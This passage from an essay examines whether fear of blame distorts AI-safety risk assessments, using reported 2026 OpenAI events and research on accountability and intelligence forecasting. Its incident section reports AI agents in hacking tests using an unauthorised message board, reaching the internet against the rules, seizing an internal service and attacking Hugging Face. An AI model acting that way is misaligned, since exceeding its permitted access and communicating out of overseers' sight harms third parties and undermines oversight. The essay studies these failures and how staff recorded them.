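OpenAI changed much of this system during 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework because its Astra model had come close to the "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It reorganised its safety staff that year and denied disbanding its Preparedness team.

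In September, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before public release.

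Staff will therefore write more, some of it earlier, when they know less about the finished model. This gives them a better reason to leave out numerical estimates, which those who fear blame can use as an excuse. Staged reviews also spread responsibility. The first reviewer can approve a model for staff use only and leave the harder question to the next reviewer, and the executive who approves the release can point to two earlier approvals. At Ford, a similar chain of sign-offs became evidence against the company.

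OpenAI has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers what California law calls catastrophic risks and EU law calls systemic risks. It applies to released models, and in some cases to internal ones that might circumvent oversight. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The complaint is poor evidence of what staff were willing to record, because they may have written an assessment that the company did not publish.

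### What staff noticed before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July while trying to solve hacking exercises. In August OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which describes several occasions when employees noticed something wrong.

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules | No response described for that month |
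| June 27 | An automated alert led responders to agents misbehaving in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | Staff shut the service down and added protections; hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | Staff detected suspicious internal activity | OpenAI alerted Hugging Face the next day and told the public on July 21 |

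By July 19, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not known its agents were attacking anyone.

On June 27, the responders traced the alert to a test in which agents were using a message board that nobody had authorised. More than a week later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not realise that the message board existed or that communication between the agents was important.

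OpenAI's account of those weeks leaves out what the responders wrote, whom they told and why they thought the test could continue. They may have filed a clear note that no leader read. They may also have thought the activity was normal, because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker. Fear of blame could also have kept them quiet, but nothing in the account suggests it, and the other explanations are more ordinary.

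OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It did not name the on-call staff, but their colleagues can probably work out who was on duty. Anyone who takes a later shift now knows that a decision to let a test continue may appear in a public report next to its consequences. They might make the defensive decision to stop tests more readily, even when they think the tests are safe, or they might let a test run and write down less about why.

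The company itself was fairly open about these mistakes, and it paid a legal price when California's lawsuit drew on its disclosures.

In September OpenAI introduced a formal process that lets anyone at the company flag suspected misbehaviour by a model for safety and alignment staff to review, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI promises to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose a case can take it to senior leadership.

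If staff use the procedure in writing, it will produce the kind of record that is missing for June, with a date and the name of the person who noticed the problem. That protects the person who reported it, because anyone who then decides the problem is minor can be blamed for that decision. Appeals go to senior leadership, whereas Anthropic also sends staff comments on its risk reports to its board and an outside trust.

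### What METR saw in six days

METR, the evaluator that later reviewed Anthropic's August report, investigated the attack with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one Redwood employee spent only six days at OpenAI, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. There was so much material that they had to rely on AI agents for most of the reading.

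They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers about how the agents had behaved and how OpenAI had assembled the data. They could request more data, which OpenAI supplied several times, but they could not search its systems themselves.

The investigation's seven questions all concerned the models or the test, not what employees had noticed, recorded or told their managers. OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13, which includes the on-call advice and the July 5 discovery but not what the team saw in May. The agreement ruled out any assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans for repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the agreement. There is therefore no independent check on the company's account of what its staff knew.

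METR gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI could also remove other non-public information. METR stated that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Trade secrecy is enough to explain the difference between the two versions.

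In a footnote in METR's report, the researchers acknowledged that their work might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They wrote that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. No one else in this case admitted as directly that other people's possible reactions had affected a safety record.

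The researchers' worry doesn't meet the definition of accountability aversion, because it was about access for future investigations and not about being punished. But a reader who found a softer sentence in METR's final text than in its drafts could not tell from the wording alone which worry had caused the change.

### The dismissals

On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the fullest account of both sides.

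OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its policies, but did not disclose details. On October 9 it called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

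The three researchers gave separate accounts of their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never finished removing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information, a news site that had published an article on how hard the model was to monitor.

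Both sides could be partly right. Korbak could have broken a rule on confidential information while doing his assigned job, and a company can enforce a genuine rule mainly against people it finds inconvenient. To judge what happened, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages in question and how OpenAI treated other employees who had done the same thing. OpenAI had published none of this when the two sides exchanged statements in October.

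Korbak added that OpenAI had given him its reason verbally, not in writing. If so, a manager there kept a consequential judgment out of the written record. The manager may have been thinking of a lawsuit. But employers in California can generally dismiss people without giving any reason, so not writing it down may also have been routine.

On October 8 the three published a four-page letter to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, both part of the approval procedure described above, and to the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They claimed that the way OpenAI had carried out and discussed the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They worried that the company would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. They asked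 it to keep its promise to place such auditors inside the company, and to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied the allegations and said it had not abandoned its safety commitment.

### Speaking to outsiders and writing for colleagues

The reasons OpenAI reportedly gave involve conversations with METR, an executive's email and the handling of sensitive information. None involves a risk estimate written for colleagues. An employee who accepted OpenAI's explanation might become much more careful with METR but still write "3%" in an internal risk assessment.

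An employee who did not accept it, or was unsure, would have more to fear. OpenAI did not say which actions had broken its rules, so colleagues could not easily tell which of their habits were safe. Wang described the message to remaining staff as "you could be next, without being told why". A dismissal can frighten people even if the employer had a good reason for it.

A reviewer who considers dismissal very unlikely could still fear it enough to change what they write. In the earlier worked example, honesty was better by only 0.3 units for a reviewer whose "3%" would delay a release. Suppose that being fired is as bad as being blamed for an accident, a loss of 100 units. If the reviewer thinks that writing "3%" adds more than 0.3 percentage points to the chance of being fired, "low" becomes the safer choice. If the reviewer believes that only contact with outsiders could lead to dismissal,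 the added chance is zero and honesty remains better.

Similar complaints at OpenAI predate these dismissals, and most of them also concern what information leaves the company. Former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks). He said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was fit to publish. His claim concerned public research, which a company can block without affecting its internal assessments.

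The case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI also dismissed in 2024, comes closer. The main official reason was that he had leaked information by sharing a brainstorming document with outside researchers. But *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* also recounts his claim that OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written a memo about its security, which he had shared with members of its board. If his account is accurate, a written warning to the people in charge made his punishment worse, which is what a reviewer deciding whether to record a danger would fear. The evidence is his recollection of what OpenAI told him. The essay reports no known denial, but companies often decline to discuss dismissals, so the lack of a denial adds little support.

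Internal and external communication are also harder to separate than the two explanations suggest. According to the 2026 letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from documents before he shared them. Someone who expects to share a document can avoid that work by leaving the details out from the start, but then colleagues don't see them either. If OpenAI places outside auditors in its offices, as it has promised, more internal documents will have outside readers. This could make assessments more careful, since an auditor may challenge a weak argument, or it could make them more guarded.

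The letter's claim that colleagues were frightened is second-hand evidence of the mood at OpenAI. The three researchers had worked closely with these colleagues and may well have heard from them, but they had also just lost their jobs and were publicly disputing the reasons. Even if they described the mood correctly, people who are afraid to speak in a meeting do not necessarily change what they write in a risk assessment. Some might write more, so they could later prove they had raised a concern.

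OpenAI could look for a change by comparing internal assessments from before and after October 1, but the result would be hard to interpret. When the news of the dismissals broke, the new procedure for flagging incidents was 15 days old, which is too short for a baseline, and the guidelines on safety cases had come out three days earlier. Those guidelines call for more documentation, so the number of written warnings could rise after the dismissals even if every author had become more cautious about what to put in them.

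## What experiments show about people who must justify a judgment

Experimenters choose at random which participants must justify a judgment, so they avoid the overlapping changes that complicate any comparison at OpenAI. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* summarises 266 experiments from articles published between 1970 and 2016. In this literature, people are accountable if they expect that they may have to justify their beliefs or actions to others. This definition covers both a student who will explain an answer to a researcher in ten minutes and a manager who may face a court in ten years, but most of the experiments are closer to the student's situation.

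### When having to justify a judgment helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed when accountability weakens a bias in judgment, when it strengthens one and when it makes no difference. People tend to think more carefully and self-critically under three conditions:

- They learn that they will have to justify themselves before they form an opinion.
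- They do not know what their audience thinks.
- The audience cares how they reached the judgment more than which judgment they reached.

People who must justify a judgment without knowing which answer will please their audience have to prepare for objections from every side. If they know the audience's opinion, agreeing with it takes less effort. If they have already taken a position, it is easier to look for arguments in its favour. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment that tested for all three responses and found each under the predicted conditions. Tetlock later told the journalist Beck (2017) that accountability almost always influences decisions, "but it's not always good".

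People who review AI deployments often work under the worse conditions. They may know that executives want to launch next month, and they may have approved an earlier version of the same model. At Anthropic, the staff who comment on a risk report start from a draft, so they know what its writers think before they finish forming their own view.

More careful thinking can also make a judgment worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked people to make predictions from useful evidence, either alone or mixed with irrelevant details. The irrelevant details weakened the predictions more when people had to justify themselves. A reviewer who carefully reads a long file could likewise give too little weight to the one test result that matters.

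That reviewer would sincerely believe the weaker estimate. Lerner and Tetlock ask whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think, and the answer affects how anyone could detect accountability aversion. Comparing a reviewer's private estimate with the written one, as section 1 proposed, reveals a reviewer who believes 3% and writes "low", but not one whose private estimate has already dropped to 1% under pressure.

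Experiments with professionals have had mixed results. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment that put staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that the people they answered to would find acceptable, at the expense of the most accurate information. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, describes a more encouraging experiment in which professional regulators and students judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. The results suggested that accountability may improve regulators' recall and keep them from giving too much weight to the information they read last.

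### The drug-approval experiment

*Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1994) reports the experiment closest to a release decision. Participants judged whether a drug was acceptable for the US market. The drug would save many more people than its side effects would kill. The experimenters varied the size of the benefits, the risk of side effects, whether the drug was already on sale, and whether participants felt accountable for their decision.

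Participants accepted a drug more readily when its benefits were larger or its risks smaller. But they were especially unwilling to accept risk when they felt accountable and the drug was not yet on sale. If such a drug carried a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were also especially likely to put off the decision or pass it to someone else. Yet they also reasoned about the problem in more complex ways, weighing several considerations and relating them to one another.

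As an invented example, suppose a new drug would save 1,000 people and kill 100. An official who approves it may have to face the families of the 100. If the official blocks it, 1,000 people die of a disease they already had, and few of their families will think of the official. Tetlock and Boettger explain the result by two processes that reinforce each other, which are that people weigh losses more heavily than gains and that they expect others to blame them for losses that follow from a change.

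They were cautious about calling this a bias, because a choice that looks irrational within one ethical framework can be reasonable within another. Someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one has a principled reason to hesitate over the drug.

Similar behaviour may occur outside the laboratory. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue that the US Food and Drug Administration worries too much about approving a harmful drug compared with withholding a useful one, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. *Barriers to prescribing and insurance approval of SGLT2 inhibitors for heart failure*, an interview study in Jordan, quotes a physician who approved drugs for an insurer as saying that if something goes wrong, "they will ask why you approved an expensive drug". The researchers concluded that this attitude often led to refusal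 or delay even when the clinical case was strong. Neither source used random assignment, so neither can separate the wish to avoid blame from other motives, such as saving money.

If a new AI model is like a drug that is not yet on sale, fear of blame should make reviewers too cautious about releasing it. That differs from the danger in section 1, where a reviewer wrote "low" and let a risky model through. Which danger is more likely may depend on what everyone treats as the default. A drug regulator starts from a product that nobody can buy, but a reviewer at an AI company may start from a launch date that executives have already announced. Delay is then the change that harms identifiable people, including the colleagues who built the product, so fear of blame could lead the reviewer to approve the release. The experiment did not test this.

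Its findings on delay are more directly relevant, because people can delay a decision to avoid being accountable for it. But the participants had no risk estimate of their own to hide, because the experimenters told them how risky the drug was. The experimenters measured how acceptable participants found it, whether they delayed the decision or passed it to someone else, and how they reasoned.

### Judging the reasoning or the result

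In most laboratory experiments, holding people accountable for their reasoning (process accountability) works better than holding them accountable for their results (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews studies in which people who were judged on their reasoning searched for information more thoroughly and were less inclined to keep investing in a failing project. It also cites an experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) in which process accountability produced better-calibrated probabilities. A person is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the events they rate as 20% likely happen.

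One proposed explanation is that people judged on their reasoning feel "socially safe" if they use a defensible method, while people judged on results become too anxious to think flexibly.

Patil and colleagues doubt that these results apply to organisations, for two reasons. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which methods their evaluators would approve of, so they had to think broadly. An employee usually does know, and can follow the approved procedure even when it is a poor one. The experimenters may also have treated people judged on their reasoning differently from people judged on results. They often invited the first group to an interview, which may have made them feel respected, but offered some of the second group only a cash bonus. The wording of a request can also matter, since "justify/defend your views" sounds more hostile than a request for help in understanding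 them.

The benefits are also not universal. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports a null result. Patil and colleagues describe another experiment in which outcome accountability hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that required people to consider the information as a whole.

The largest test came from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned 1,850 people to one of three kinds of accountability for ten months. About a third of them worked alone and the rest in teams. They could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and revise their probabilities until each outcome was known.

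One group was accountable only for accuracy. A second was accountable only for the quality of its forecasting process, and received a monthly score out of 100. Half of that score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as making more forecasts per question. The other half was based on ratings of the written reasons by forecasters outside the experiment, who did not see the writer's name or probability. The third group was accountable for accuracy and process equally.

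The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it occurs, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)², or 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages:

| What forecasters answered for | Mean Brier score |
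|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 |
| Accuracy and process equally | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

The gap between the first and last rows is about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly the difference between giving the correct answer to a yes-or-no question a 63% chance and giving it 59%. The gap grew during the tournament, which may explain why single-session experiments had found the opposite. The difference was less clear when the researchers compared individual forecasters. On average, those who were held accountable for their process did slightly worse by the Brier score but not by another measure of error.

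A comparison group that was not held accountable scored much worse, at 0.411. The researchers had recruited these people separately and given them no forecasting training, so the groups differed in more than accountability. Training made no detectable difference in another comparison, which removes it as an alternative explanation, but the difference in recruitment could still explain some of the gap.

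The people judged on their process wrote more persuasive explanations, which led readers to revise a forecast 10.6% of the time, against 8.2% for the people judged on accuracy. About 85% of all revisions were improvements, but those prompted by the more persuasive group helped no more on average. Someone who reads a well-argued sign-off with no probability in it may be more inclined to agree, but has no better guarantee that a change of mind is an improvement.

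### Why a tournament score differs from blame

Chang and colleagues' results seem to contradict section 1, where judging people by outcomes gave them a reason to be vague. The main difference is in how people lost points. Suppose that a forecaster believes a yes-or-no event has probability *p* but writes *q*. The forecaster's expected Brier score is:

2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(*q* − *p*)²

The first term does not depend on what the forecaster writes. The second is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the forecaster expects the best score from writing exactly what they believe. Overstating a risk worsens the expected score as much as understating it by the same amount.

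The tournament and blame are both forms of outcome accountability, but only the tournament rewards people for giving an honest number. When the reviewers in section 1 can be blamed, they could gain by either understating or exaggerating a risk.

An AI developer could not simply copy the tournament, because its scoring barely separates accurate estimates of rare events from understated ones. If a reviewer believes the risk of serious harm is 3%, writing "3%" gives an expected score of 0.0582 and writing "1%" gives 0.0590, where lower is better. Most releases would cause no serious harm, and after each of those a reviewer who wrote "1%" would score slightly better. Suppose the true risk were always 3% and one release's outcome did not affect another's. The honest reviewer's average lead would exceed twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck, only after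 more than 1,100 releases, which is more frontier models than any developer releases.

The tournament had far better conditions, with more than 130 questions that all had clear answers within months. A company could create similar conditions for smaller predictions, such as how many times a safety filter will fail next quarter. That would show which reviewers are well calibrated on ordinary failures, but those reviewers may still be poor at estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

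The tournament website also required forecasters to enter a number, so they could not write "low", and they had no reason to think a lawyer would read their forecasts years later. The experiment therefore shows how accountability affected the accuracy of probabilities that people had to give, but not whether the same people would have chosen to record them in a permanent file.

### What public managers admit

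Surveys come closer to real decisions, but they rely on what people admit. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration and promised them anonymity. The managers were told that decision makers frequently choose an option that protects themselves over the one that is best for the organisation, and were then asked how many of their 10 most important decisions in the past 12 months "had a defensive component".

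The managers reported an average of 2.5 defensive decisions. Eighty percent reported at least one, and 17% said that at least half of their decisions were defensive. The pattern appeared at every level of the hierarchy.

Artinger and colleagues consider these figures conservative, because people tend to underreport behaviour that reflects badly on them. The survey also relied on managers to forward the invitation to their subordinates, and managers who feared the answers may not have done so. The researchers estimated that between 1,500 and 2,700 of about 20,000 managers received it. But the question could also have inflated the answers. It presented defensive decisions as common, which makes them easier to admit, and a "component" could be a minor motive in a decision the manager would have made anyway.

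The survey also covered motives other than fear of a damaging record. Of the 298 usable examples that managers supplied, 35% were about avoiding conflict and 19% about giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague despite expecting them to harm the team, "because I was shying away from the conflict". In another example, nobody had made the effort to replace a bad IT supplier, which sounds more like inertia than self-protection. Unlike most doctors, most of the managers did not regard legal consequences as an important reason.

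A reviewer who rates a risk "low" to avoid an argument with the product team would fit this pattern, but the motive would be avoiding conflict rather than accountability aversion, and legal protection would do little to change it. However, staff at a US company that California is suing may worry about courts more than German officials do.

Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams treated mistakes as something to learn from, with a correlation of −0.31. The same managers described both their teams and their decisions, so those who were unhappy at work might have described both negatively.

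Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) later tested the causal claim in an experiment. *Coping with uncertainty* describes how they gave 315 managers in a large organisation realistic scenarios in which they could choose a personally safer option. Managers made more defensive choices when people did not feel safe taking risks in the team and its leader was also not honest and consistent. Neither condition had a significant effect by itself. According to a summary in *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (Tran, Nandula and colleagues, 2025), about 18% made the most defensive choices when both conditions were present, compared with 12% when the team felt unsafe but the leader was honest.

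These choices were about imaginary situations, and like the earlier survey they concerned what managers would do, not what they would write down. A manager can truthfully record the reasons for a defensive decision, or leave out the reasons for a good one.

Participants in the 2025 study also classed about 20% of their own most important decisions in the past year as defensive, but estimated the figure for their colleagues at about 34%. The researchers suspect that people were reluctant to admit their own defensive decisions. Participants may also have judged their colleagues too harshly, since they had to guess at their colleagues' reasons.

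## Intelligence analysts and numerical probabilities

Government intelligence analysts face a choice much like an AI reviewer's. They judge how likely a threat is, write that judgment down for people who can act on it, and may later have to explain it to an inquiry. US agencies have argued since the 1950s over whether analysts should state the likelihood as a number.

### Kent's "serious possibility"

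The argument over numerical probabilities began with a misunderstanding about a US intelligence estimate from March 1951, which described an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies as "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials who had agreed to the wording, what odds he had in mind. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This shocked the diplomat, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the sentence what odds they had meant. One had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between.

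Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that gave five terms fixed meanings. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5. Some colleagues laughed at it. Others, whom Kent called "poets", thought writers could convey only a general sense of such uncertain matters, and that numbers gave their words a bogus precision. Kent counted himself among the "mathematicians", but he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) describes a later study that found 119 CIA analysts used 170 different phrases to express probability.

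Kent also suspected that analysts used vague language to avoid blame. He wrote that they look, consciously or not, for an expression that "either absolves us completely of the responsibility" or keeps the estimate far enough away "not to implicate us". One of his examples was "serious possibility". Others were "apparently" and "reportedly", which hide who is making the judgment. Kent included himself in this criticism, but his only evidence was his own experience.

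He also described an opposite pressure. By convention, analysts could not write that something was impossible to estimate, and officials who received such an answer would ask what the analysts were paid for. Analysts could use a vague phrase to respond without inventing a figure. Some vagueness that looks evasive may therefore have come from analysts who did not know the answer and were not allowed to say so.

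### The 1976 experiment and the current rules

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, tried stating probabilities as numbers in the 1970s. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces the experiment to senior Pentagon officials who were tired of phrases such as "it is believed". Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director that decade, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, analysts could too.

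In January 1976 the agency began printing percentages in selected reports. It then surveyed 750 readers of one series, and most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages. From July it put them on every major judgment in that series. The practice lasted until at least August 1977, and probably about two years longer. Marchio says it ended because its sponsors left, many readers did not much care, and some analysts lacked training or worried about false precision, and he does not list fear of blame among the reasons.

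By 2015 the DIA had reversed its position. A note on writing standards dated January 5 that year told analysts that the agency "does not condone the use of probability percentages in its products". It is unclear whether the DIA still enforces this rule.

The standard for all US intelligence agencies is more favourable to numbers. It grew out of the 2002 estimate that wrongly concluded Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. According to the National Intelligence University, that failure and the attacks of September 11, 2001 led Congress to require checks on whether analysts properly express uncertainty, and a directive followed in 2007. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the office that oversees the agencies. It sets out two interchangeable terms for each of seven ranges:

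| Terms | Range |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

A later amendment requires agencies to train analysts in the standards every year, and an index of directives kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) still listed the document in July 2026. Analysts may follow the standards less closely in practice. An intelligence veteran wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used this framework. British defence intelligence has a similar scale of six ranges, which Dhami criticised for having gaps. For example, it has no term for a probability of 12%. NATO guidance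 also pairs words with probability ranges.

These scales are more informative than Anthropic's "low" and "very low", which have no published ranges. But the US scale would work poorly for an AI reviewer, because it was designed for questions about wars and elections. Its lowest category covers both a 1% risk and a 5% risk, and it has no term for a 0.1% risk.

### The worry about false rigour

Finished intelligence reports have rarely expressed uncertainty in numbers. Dhami cites a review of 379 declassified US estimates from 1964 to 1994, of which 4% expressed uncertainty numerically and 18% did not assess the uncertainty of their forecast.

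Alan Barnes, who ran a division of Canadian intelligence analysts, recorded why they were reluctant to use numerical probabilities. In Dhami's summary, they found it hard to give a number when the probability couldn't be calculated, thought a number would suggest false precision, and worried that managers would use the numbers to score the analysts. Only the last reason concerns a risk to the analysts themselves.

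The official reason for avoiding numerical probabilities is that they suggest false precision. The US National Intelligence Council wrote in 2007 that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". If that worry is right, people who read numbers should act more boldly and feel less need for further information. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, and on a larger sample recruited online. Participants read about proposed operations, such as a raid to free hostages. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, and others that there was a 65% chance. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they supported the raid and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

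Among the 199 officials who read only the hostage scenario, the results went against the official worry:

| | Read words | Read numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the raid | 5.33 | 4.52 |
| Support for waiting | 3.14 | 4.11 |

The other 208 officials read about three operations. On average, numbers lowered their support by only 0.1 points, a difference that could easily be chance. In the online sample, numbers lowered support by about half a point. The experiment therefore gives no sign that numbers make officials reckless and fairly good evidence that they can make people more careful. The researchers could not tell whether people were more careful because they thought harder about the risk or because they disliked basing decisions on figures.

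If executives react the same way, a reviewer who gives a risk as a percentage is more likely to cause a delay than one who describes it in words. Reviewers who want the launch to go ahead, or who don't want to annoy colleagues, would then have a reason to use words even if they didn't fear being blamed for an accident.

### What readers lose when a word replaces a number

The objection about false rigour also assumes that a precise estimate contains no more real information than a vague one. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption on 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people. The forecasts were made between 2011 and 2015 in the government-sponsored tournaments that also produced the accountability experiment in the previous section. The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a verbal category, so a forecast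 of 62% became 67.5%, the middle of "likely". They then measured how much this worsened the Brier score, which rises with error.

| Categories | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, best 2% |
|---|---|---|
| The seven official US ranges | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three levels (low, moderate, high) | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two levels (likely or not) | 31.4% | 562.0% |

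A few questions with very large losses inflate the best forecasters' average loss, but their median loss with two levels was still a severe 142%. Most forecasters lose very little accuracy with the official US scale, so an agency that used it consistently could keep expressing probabilities in words.

The seven equal ranges do the most damage at the low end, where a single range covers 0 to 14% and treats a 1% risk like a 12% risk. When the researchers rounded the best forecasters' estimates within that range, the average error rose by 86%. For forecasters as a whole, the same rounding slightly improved the median score, because many of their extreme estimates were too extreme. Replacing "2%" with "low" may therefore lose information when the estimate comes from an exceptionally good reviewer of AI deployments, but may not when it comes from an ordinary one.

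The calculation also assumes that every reader takes a word to mean the middle of its range. Kent's colleagues differed by 60 percentage points over the meaning of a phrase they had approved together, so the losses from undefined words are probably larger than calculated.

### The difficulty of translation

The complaint that numbers are an unnatural way to express a judgment has more support. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked people questions such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Participants answered either in percentages or with one of seven terms on a printed scale. The researchers converted both sets of answers to common values to score them fairly.

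Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse on average than those who used words. They were overconfident: their estimates averaged 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who used words. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because people may have used "remote" only for tiny probabilities, although the scale applied it to probabilities up to 14%. Two other scoring methods reduced the officials' gap to 6% and 8%.

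The least accurate participants had most of the trouble. Among those with better than median accuracy, there was no significant difference between words and numbers. The researchers suspect that training would fix much of the problem, and an hour of it noticeably improved forecasts in the tournaments. Difficulty translating judgments into numbers is therefore a good reason to train analysts before asking them for numbers, rather than to forbid numbers.

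### The fear of being pinned down

Verbal estimates are easier than numbers to reinterpret after the event. An analyst who wrote that an attack was "possible", rather than giving it a 15% chance, can claim to have warned of it if it happens and to have doubted it if it does not.

If people expect criticism for numbers they cannot reinterpret, they should hedge by moving their estimates towards 50%. The second experiment tested this prediction, and the participants moved their estimates away from 50% instead. But survey volunteers have little to lose from a wrong answer, so the result is weak evidence about analysts whose careers depend on their reports.

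The best evidence from real work comes from Barnes's division. He gave each approved term a number, so that "very unlikely" meant 1 in 10, and analysts recorded the number beside the forecast. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined about six years of the division's reports, written by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. In about 94% of the 1,514 forecasts they could score, the analysts had given a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't.

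The division kept the numbers in internal versions of its reports and removed them from the versions it sent out. Analysts will evidently write numbers when a manager makes it routine, which supports the view that they usually omit them out of habit. But removing the numbers also reduced the analysts' exposure to blame from outsiders, so we can't tell from this case whether analysts usually omit them out of habit or fear.

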